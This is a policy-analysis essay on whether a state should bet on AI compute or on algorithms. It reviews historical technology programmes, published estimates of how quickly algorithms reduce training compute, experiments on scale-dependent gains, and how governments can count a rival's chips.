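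The committee had some reason for optimism. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, had started to produce results that companies would pay for. But Koichi Furukawa, a Japanese computer scientist whose summary Kahaner reproduced, acknowledged that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project began. The researchers then discovered that Prolog had no built-in way to run many operations at once, so they had to design a new language.

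The ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four, 21 billion on the three after that and 3.6 billion on an extra final year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

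The Fifth Generation project succeeded by its own measure. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, published by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes the result as the most powerful symbol-processing capability in the world, with about 1,000 processors in total. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the enormous gains from parallelism.

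But few people outside the project could use the result. Most of the large programs ran properly only on the project's special machines, while researchers and companies elsewhere were buying ordinary workstations whose mass-produced processors improved every year. The ministry had to fund two more years of work, largely to make the software run on such workstations. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) reported that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

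John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted much of this. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that urged the United States to match Japan, he wrote that the parallel machines were straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work. He thought the larger aim of intelligent machines was doubtful because it needed scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". Common-sense reasoning was one of the goals, but when McCarthy visited the institute and asked who was working on it, he learned that no one was.

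The United States responded to Japan with a larger bet. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which covered chips, parallel computers and AI software. DARPA promised the air force an automated assistant for pilots, the navy software for managing battles, and the army robotic vehicles. According to *Computer technology*, John Alic's review of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, its managers tried at least eight management schemes and changed its goals repeatedly. After about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a broader effort to build supercomputers for numerical work. Its best-known supplier, Thinking Machines, sold 90% of its parallel computers to government agencies and defence contractors, and went bankrupt.

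Alic nevertheless thinks it misleading to call the programme a failure, partly because its many aims could not be judged by a common measure and partly because military research can take decades to produce results. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the goals were premature. Both programmes were broadly right about parallel hardware, since today's AI models run on chips that perform huge numbers of operations at once. But the methods that eventually made good use of this hardware were neural networks, which learn from data, whereas the Fifth Generation project had built its machines for hand-written rules.

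### Why the bets failed

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and each cause could affect a bet on compute differently from a bet on algorithms.

| Cause | Clearest cases | Danger to a bet on compute | Danger to a bet on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap countermeasure | Bombers, torpedo boats | A rival trains its own model on the leader's outputs | A rival with more chips adopts the method |
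| A missing supporting technology | Torpedo boats, pentomic divisions | Too little electricity, or too few people able to run a huge cluster | Too little compute to test or use the method |
| The wrong measure of success | Pentomic divisions, Fifth Generation | Counting chips that no single lab can use together | Judging methods by their results on small models |
| Faster commercial progress | Fifth Generation | Newer chips make the state's purchases obsolete | Companies find a better method first |

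The worst of these dangers for a country with few chips may be that its rival adopts the same method. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns against the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. Around 1970 the United States learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. In 1971 its defence secretary called this the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon did the same. Its missiles could lift more, so each could carry more warheads than an American one. The technique multiplied a country's lifting power much as an algorithm multiplies its compute, so the side with the bigger missiles gained more once both sides had it.

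Radar helped British fighters stop German bombers, but a bet on compute faces no obvious equivalent. Although distillation does not stop the leader from using its chips, it lets a follower catch up cheaply, which can shorten the period in which the leader profits from having the best model. A state that expected a large cluster to give it years of advantage could therefore lose that bet even if the cluster worked perfectly.

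A bet on compute may be more likely to be judged by the wrong measure, because chips are easy to count. The pentomic division let the army show politicians a modern force with nuclear weapons, and Japan's engineers could report ever more logical inferences per second. These results were real but didn't meet either country's needs. A government could make the same mistake by reporting how many chips its data centres hold if its labs lack the skill to use them together.

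The Fifth Generation project also shows that a bet on hardware can hide a bet on algorithms. Its machines were built for logic programming and lost most of their value when the field moved to other methods. Today's AI chips are more flexible because developers can program them for any method that relies mainly on the same kind of arithmetic. The risk is higher for a state that buys more specialized chips, and it would be greatest if a new method needed a different kind of hardware.

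Any public programme that works apart from industry risks being overtaken by commercial progress. *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article, puts IBM's research spending in 1982 at 370 billion yen, nearly seven times what the Japanese ministry spent on its project in eleven years. The gap is wider now. In 2024, OpenAI spent about twelve times the Japanese project's whole budget on research and development compute, before adjusting for inflation. A state that buys compute for its leading companies, or removes obstacles to their data centres, is less exposed to this risk than one that builds a separate national system.

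McCarthy's objection applies mainly to algorithms, because a government can set a delivery date for chips but not for a discovery. He therefore opposed a single national plan and wanted officials to choose among researchers' own proposals. He noted that integrated circuits grew out of an approach the US government refused to support in 1960.

### What these failures can't settle

These four cases cannot show how often such bets fail, because they were selected for having failed. They are also unusually famous. Few people outside the field remember the US Navy's railgun, which fired projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years, then cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out too quickly and ships could not supply enough power. Estimating the failure rate fairly would require a list of every large bet on one capability,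 including obscure failures and successes that now look inevitable, and historians have not compiled one.

Some commitments to a single approach succeeded. During the 1970s and 1980s the United States invested heavily in precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, and the sensors and networks to direct them, so that it could resist larger Soviet forces without using nuclear weapons. In 1991 an American-led coalition used these weapons against Iraq's Soviet-style army and drove it out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign with very few coalition casualties. Iraq was much weaker than the Soviet Union, so the war did not fully test the original bet, but the weapons worked and rivals have been adapting to them ever since.

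Hindsight also makes the critics of failed projects look wiser than they may have been, because successful projects had critics too. In 1977 government auditors objected to the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Even in 1991 a soldier's receiver weighed eight kilograms. Today the American armed forces worry that they depend on GPS too much. A government that cancelled every project respectable critics doubted would have avoided the Fifth Generation, but it would also have cancelled GPS.

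The critics' most useful warnings were about things people could check at the time. French officers knew how long a torpedo boat could stay at sea, American officers knew how many trucks a division had, and McCarthy needed to ask only one question to learn that nobody was working on common sense. Both critics and supporters were much less reliable when they predicted which technology would matter in thirty years. A government today can find out whether a planned data centre has enough electricity, or whether its researchers have enough chips to test their ideas at scale, but it has no comparable way to check whether the next important algorithm will make those chips more or less valuable.

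## Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms save compute

Researchers can't predict when the next important algorithm will arrive, but they can measure how quickly earlier ones reduced the compute needed for a given result. The faster that requirement falls, the sooner a country with few chips will be able to match what the leader has today, while a slow decline could mean that a shortage of chips holds the country back for years. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

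Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers account for growth in compute and count the remaining improvement as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists infer technological progress from economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. The remainder also includes the effects of anything else researchers fail to account for.

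### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The simpler of two methods starts from a fixed level of capability, such as a test score. Researchers list the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute, and keep each one that used less compute than all earlier models on the list. They draw a trend line through these models. If compute on that line falls to a third of its previous level each year, the annual gain is 3-fold.

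Hernandez and Brown found their 44-fold gain in image recognition this way, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, as the fixed level. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with 1/44 of the compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) technical governance team applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher drew a separate line for each of twelve levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median line implied a 16-fold compute saving per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data implied nearly 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

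One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove these results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to reach their scores, so the next model to match them looks far more efficient even if its methods are ordinary. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The median is still the safer figure, since one or two unusual models have little effect on it.

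The method becomes unreliable when very few models define a line. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a fivefold saving every month would compound to about 244-million-fold in a year.

Scher set out to measure *catch-up*, meaning how little compute others need to reach a capability level once somebody has reached it. Later developers know that the level is attainable, and they can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model has neither advantage, so a 16-fold catch-up rate does not mean that algorithms advance the frontier that fast.

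Training compute is often secret, but the price of using a model is public, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tracks how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls. One of its analyses uses only open-weight models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in price is about 3-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds a fall of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, but this is the full drop in what users pay, including the part that comes from cheaper chips. Both figures concern running a model, so they are more relevant to how many copies a country can run than to which models it can train.

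### Fitting capability to compute and date

The second method uses every model in a dataset, including those that did not set records. Researchers fit an equation that predicts a model's capability from its compute and its release date, then compare the two effects.

Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms save compute depend heavily on how much researchers think compute helps. Suppose that among models released at the same time, those with ten times the compute score 2 points higher, and that among models with equal compute, those released a year later score 1 point higher. A year of progress then raises scores as much as multiplying compute by the square root of 10, or about 3.2, since two such increases make a tenfold increase. But if ten times the compute had raised scores by only 1 point, the same year of progress would have been equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

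Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports an early application of this method to a hundred image recognition models. Better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models from 2012 to 2023. They collected more than 200 results on two standard bodies of text and looked at how badly each model predicted the next word. They covered only *pre-training*, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their equation was:

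prediction error = E + A / (q₁ × N)^α + B / (q₂ × D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. E is the error that no model can eliminate, and q₁ and q₂ describe how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its text. Ho and colleagues assumed that both efficiencies grow at a steady rate, and chose the rates and the other constants that best fit the data.

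By one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, a nearly 3-fold saving each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total saving at roughly 22,000-fold, over a period in which the compute used grew about ten-million-fold.

The published version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much wider range for the halving time than Epoch AI's summary of the paper. The summary gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which informs governments, cites a 2024 study for a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which is close to the summary's interval and much narrower than the published one.

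A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), replaces text prediction with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The researchers first estimated the effect of compute on a model's score by comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They then subtracted this effect from every model's score and treated the rest as algorithmic quality. The estimated annual gain ranged from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, depending on which family of models they used in the first step. Among the models with the best algorithmic quality of their time, it was about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

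In February 2026, Ho reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho trusts the rough size of the gain more than any one number, because different methods all give a gain of at least several-fold. One simple comparison suggests a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

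The newest pooled figure is lower still, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which combined four estimates in October. This doesn't directly contradict Ho, because Tadepalli was estimating how fast AI systems become cheaper to run and so relied mainly on the price-based work of Gundlach and colleagues.

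### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from missing data. Companies often do not disclose training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Few benchmarks cover a long period because they saturate, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Information is scarcest about *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The main annual figure Ho could find for it was Anthropic's informal estimate of 3-fold, which came with no reasoning.

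Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a deeper problem with the 2024 equation that better records would not fix. Ho and colleagues assumed that all labs are equally efficient in any given year. But some labs have better methods than others, and each lab considers how good its methods are when it decides how much compute and data to use.

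If weaker labs make up for worse methods by using far more data than the best labs, models trained on more data will look only slightly better than the others. A statistician will then underestimate the effect of data, attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated rate will be too low. In one set of Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second, although the exact sizes of the errors depend on assumptions Whitfill had to make.

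Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate was too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13%. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their dataset. But Ho now calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

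The assumption that all labs are equally efficient is particularly bad for a state comparing itself with a rival. The state needs to know whether one country's labs have better methods than the other's, and an estimate that assumes they are equal cannot show this.

Better data explains another part of the disagreement. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain such a gain and suspects that much of it came from better data. Beren Millidge similarly compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to more data and to data chosen for the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on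 random web pages and is probably better at recalling obscure content from them. Rising benchmark scores therefore partly reflect how well developers have matched their training data to the tests.

This may also help explain why estimates from benchmarks tend to exceed those from text prediction. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach credits the researcher Steven Byrnes with pointing out that the value of better data could differ substantially between the two kinds of test. Gundlach is less convinced than Millidge that better text was the main improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably chose an inefficient balance between model size and the amount of text, so some of the later saving came from using data more sensibly.

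Progress is slower in small models, for which researchers can check everything. Gundlach studied a public contest to train a model roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error on fixed data as quickly as possible, in which contestants document every record. Efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year from the original GPT-2 of 2019, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports almost the same rate from an experiment, 1.57-fold a year for newer recipes and newer data together. Both studies leave out post-training and any gain that appears only in large models, so their estimates are probably too low for the frontier.

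Scale-dependent improvements can also make a trend misleading, because measured efficiency will rise every year as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies avoid most of this distortion by measuring progress every few months, so that the scale of their runs changes little between measurements. The companies have not published the data that would confirm this guess.

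### The jump from reasoning models

A steady trend can also miss a sudden change. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers create them in post-training by rewarding a model for reaching correct solutions.

In August 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The estimated gain in compute efficiency was roughly 10-fold on tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). At 3-fold a year, that is more than two years of progress in one step. No one could have predicted this gain from the 2024 study, because its data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training.

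The gain was greatest for problems whose answers a computer can check. But a reasoning model produces much more text for each answer, so developers saved training compute partly by using more compute each time someone ran the model. This matters to a country that has enough chips to train a good model but too few to run it widely.

A forecaster in 2023 could have widened the interval to allow for unexpected algorithmic advances, but had no basis for predicting when one would come or which lab would make it. The timing and the lab matter most to a state hoping that algorithms will overcome a rival's lead in compute.

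### What a planner can do with the range

A rival with a tenth of the compute needed today for some capability can reach that capability once algorithms have cut the requirement tenfold. The wait in years is log 10 divided by the log of the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models and fixed data | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
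| Tadepalli, four estimates pooled | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, text prediction | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Scher, median for catch-up | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average for catch-up | 60-fold | 7 months |

The wait would be longer than estimated here if the rival didn't learn the new methods as soon as they existed, and shorter if it got more chips in the meantime.

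A planner can conclude that limits on chips delay a rival's access to a fixed capability but do not prevent it permanently. The delay in the table ranges from seven months to nearly five years, so it could be too short to pass a law or long enough to prepare defences. A policy that works only at one end of that range relies on an estimate that may be wrong.

The range also helps in deciding how often to revise proposed rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, warns that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that dangerous models might eventually need too little compute for anyone to monitor. If a capability takes $1 billion of compute today, at constant chip prices it would take $37 million after three years at 3-fold a year and $1 million at 10-fold.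 At 60-fold it would take less than $5,000, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last three years. Reviewing the threshold every three years would be far too slow at either of the two lower rates.

A planner cannot use these rates to forecast who will lead, because the leader benefits from the same improvements. The estimates also cover years when companies were rapidly adding both chips and researchers, so they do not show how much faster algorithms would improve if a government paid for more researchers without also adding chips.

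Whitfill suggests that researchers could get better evidence by running experiments in which they control the compute and the algorithms, or by finding an event that changed how much compute labs had without changing the quality of their methods. Export controls may not be such an event, because engineers who are short of chips may look for different methods.

AI companies probably already hold much of the missing evidence, and Davidson wants them to publish it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in a model of whether AI research could start to accelerate by itself, more than knowing the other five inputs combined. Governments could also ask for the figures in confidence, but each could do so only with companies in its jurisdiction. The United States could therefore learn how fast the leading labs are improving, but China could learn this only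 about its own labs.

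## Experiments on who gains from better algorithms

Experimenters can avoid many of the biases in these estimates by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and later revised. They looked for the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold saving in compute that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They found that most inventions saved little, and that the largest saving grew with the amount of compute a lab used.

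### Removing one improvement at a time

In an *ablation* experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

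Most single changes cut the compute needed by less than 2-fold. The largest saving, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text saved 1.44-fold. Different schedules for slowing the learning during training made less than a 5% difference.

The savings from individual components also did not multiply when the components were combined. Based on separate tests, restoring older versions of four components together should have raised the compute requirement 3.55-fold, but it raised it only 1.33-fold. A comparison of two whole designs showed a similar shortfall. The older LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a compact memory of what came before. The Transformer, which replaced it after 2017, can look back directly at every earlier word. Multiplying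 the separate savings predicted that the modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each newer part contributed. A government would make the same mistake if it estimated a rival's efficiency by multiplying the published savings from each method the rival is known to use.

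### Training the same designs at different sizes

A *scaling experiment* trains a design at many sizes to measure how quickly it improves with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips.

At a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers fitted a curve to each design, after subtracting the error that no model can eliminate:

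avoidable error = A / (compute)^α

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore cut the LSTM's avoidable error by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%. With its four components restored to older versions, the Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes since 2017 had hardly affected how fast the design improved with compute.

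Gundlach and colleagues used calculation to identify a second improvement whose benefit depends on scale. A lab can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and text should grow about equally. If the 2022 formula is right, following the older advice wastes almost no compute in a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the run uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Nobody knows how many labs followed the older advice.

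The researchers then extended their curves to 2023 budgets and reconstructed the total saving since the LSTM. Because savings multiply, they calculated each share on a logarithmic scale, where a 10-fold saving counts as half of a 100-fold saving.

| Source of the saving | Size by 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
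| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large as the reconstruction. Better data or many small improvements might account for the difference.

Most of this saving depended on labs making their training runs larger. Forethought, which worked from an earlier version of the MIT paper, reports a 21,400-fold saving between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only a 155-fold saving if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold saving they expect from a decade of better chips.

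### Parallel and diverging curves

Suppose one lab has 1 unit of compute and another has 10, and both adopt the same new method. The table shows each lab's effective compute relative to the old method.

| New method | Smaller lab | Larger lab | Larger lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Parallel curves: saves both labs 3-fold | 3 | 30 | 10-fold |
| Diverging curves: saves 3-fold and 7.3-fold | 3 | 73 | 24-fold |
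| Converging curves: saves 3-fold and 2-fold | 3 | 20 | 7-fold |

The diverging case uses the measured exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer. If most important methods behave like this, compute and algorithms are not fully separate options for a state. Buying chips also increases what it gains from every method its researchers discover or copy. If it funds only research, it has to use its discoveries at a small scale, where they save the least compute.

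This holds only if both labs have the method. According to the MIT reconstruction, a lab in 2023 that alone had the Transformer and the right balance of model size and training text could have matched a rival that used LSTMs and had about 1,300 times as much compute. No country has that large a lead in chips. The Transformer's inventors published it in 2017, so no lab had this advantage. But the fact that gains from algorithms depend on scale does not rule out that a country with few chips could get ahead with a method only it has.

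Such a method may be hard to keep exclusive, however. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because their benefit becomes too large to miss. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. A leader with many chips could therefore rediscover a follower's secret method more easily than the follower could rediscover the leader's.

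### Weaknesses of the MIT experiments

The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the reconstruction extends the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the exponents can greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the estimated total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the saving in each case, so the conclusion that they dominate is more robust than the 3,360-fold estimate.

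Poor tuning could also produce a false difference in exponents. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and the best settings change as models grow. Two studies of *optimizers*, the procedures that make these changes, show how large the effect of tuning can be. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with the standard one, AdamW. The best reduced the compute needed 1.4-fold in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion, so the curves converged.

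A few months later, in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different rule to adjust the optimizers' settings as models grew. Three of the newer optimizers then reduced the compute needed about 1.4-fold across models from 0.19 billion to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the saving quickly vanished as models grew. Prediction error falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in error can look like a 40% difference in compute.

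The LSTM is especially vulnerable to this problem. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both designs, but accept that a more thorough search might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM outperforms the Transformer at equal compute, because it needs less compute to process text and can therefore be larger. The MIT result thus applies to the LSTMs of the 2010s, not to every model that reads one word at a time.

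The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method researchers compare against. Suppose a lab trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with a fixed 2-fold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, and only adds compute. Its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A government relying on the LSTM comparison could therefore mistake a rival's added compute for better algorithms.

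The largest gain came from the Transformer, which every leading lab has had for years, so it explains much of the past decade's progress but little of the gap between American and Chinese labs today. The post-2017 changes that the MIT team tested produced nearly parallel curves, so they would not change the labs' ranking. The experiments did not cover data or post-training, where labs have since made some of their largest gains.

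### Evidence from larger models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold saving for *mixture-of-experts* models, which divide part of the network into many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group found instead that the saving grew with compute. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and predicted that the saving would exceed 7-fold at 10²² operations. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters at a time and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

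This is the best support for scale dependence near the budgets the MIT team extrapolated to, although the evidence that the saving grows with scale comes mainly from smaller runs. If Tian and colleagues are right, the designs Chinese labs use to make the most of limited chips give an even larger benefit to a rival with more chips.

A larger-scale experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of a Transformer's attention layers, which look back at earlier words, with modern layers that carry a memory forward. They trained the 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, using over 2 × 10²³ operations, more than ten times the compute budget in the MIT reconstruction. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the original Transformer's prediction error and 49% fewer to match its score on a broad knowledge test.

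Merrill and colleagues project from smaller runs that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. But they found no statistically significant difference between the two designs' exponents, so the curves may be parallel. Even if the projection is right, the saving grows far more slowly than it did in the move from the LSTM to the Transformer.

Some improvements in data appear to favour the lab with less compute. Developers usually filter web text and train on the small part that looks best. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of many sizes on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters than without one, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. Larger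 models even benefited from extra documents with shuffled words.

Filtering will remain useful for now, though. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a standard collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would give better results at about 10³⁰ operations, at least a thousand times more than today's largest training runs use. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds a gradual shift instead, with the best policy for one collection moving from keeping the top 3% of the text towards keeping the top 10% as compute grew. Better filtering may therefore help a frontier lab less than it helped the small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and a state with few chips may gain relatively more from careful data work.

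There is less evidence on post-training. Forethought thinks the methods behind reasoning models probably depend on scale, because a model learns from rewards only if it sometimes solves the problem, and small models stop improving early. No published experiment measures how the compute saving from these methods changes with scale. Epoch AI gives a reason for caution about scale dependence in general. Models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms would.

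### An experiment that would settle more of it

A larger training run would be a stronger test of the LSTM result. If the MIT curves stay straight, an LSTM should need about 10²⁰ operations to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸. This run would extend the range of the LSTM runs about a thousandfold, using less than a thousandth of the compute that Merrill and colleagues spent on their hybrid. If a well-tuned LSTM matched the Transformer with far less compute than predicted, the 352-fold estimate would be too high.

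A state choosing where to invest needs the same test for newer methods. Researchers could train models with every combination of the best public training recipes and data from 2020, 2023 and 2026, using budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations. They would have to retune each combination at each size, include post-training, and score the models on useful tasks as well as on predicting text. They should publish their forecasts for the largest runs before starting them, so that nobody could adjust the curves afterwards.

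Diverging curves would strengthen the case for compute. Parallel curves would mean that shared methods leave the ranking unchanged, which would give a state more reason to seek methods it could keep to itself. The results could also differ between data, model design and post-training, and a country with few chips would then know which kind of research to fund. Outside researchers could run this test only on public methods, while the leading labs could also run it on their secret ones.

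## What governments can see of a rival's compute and models

A government cannot test methods that a rival keeps secret, so it has to judge the rival from outside, where compute is much easier to see than algorithms. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines. A few factories make nearly all the chips inside, and customs offices record many of the shipments. An algorithm leaves few such traces until its developer publishes a paper or releases a model.

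### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had been falling. If American companies owned two-thirds of the total, they had about 13 times as much as Chinese companies. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency that the ratio was only about seven to one.

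Counts like these can disagree because a chip's owner, location and user may be in different countries. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A count by location would include that data centre in the US total and would not show whose models the chips run. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

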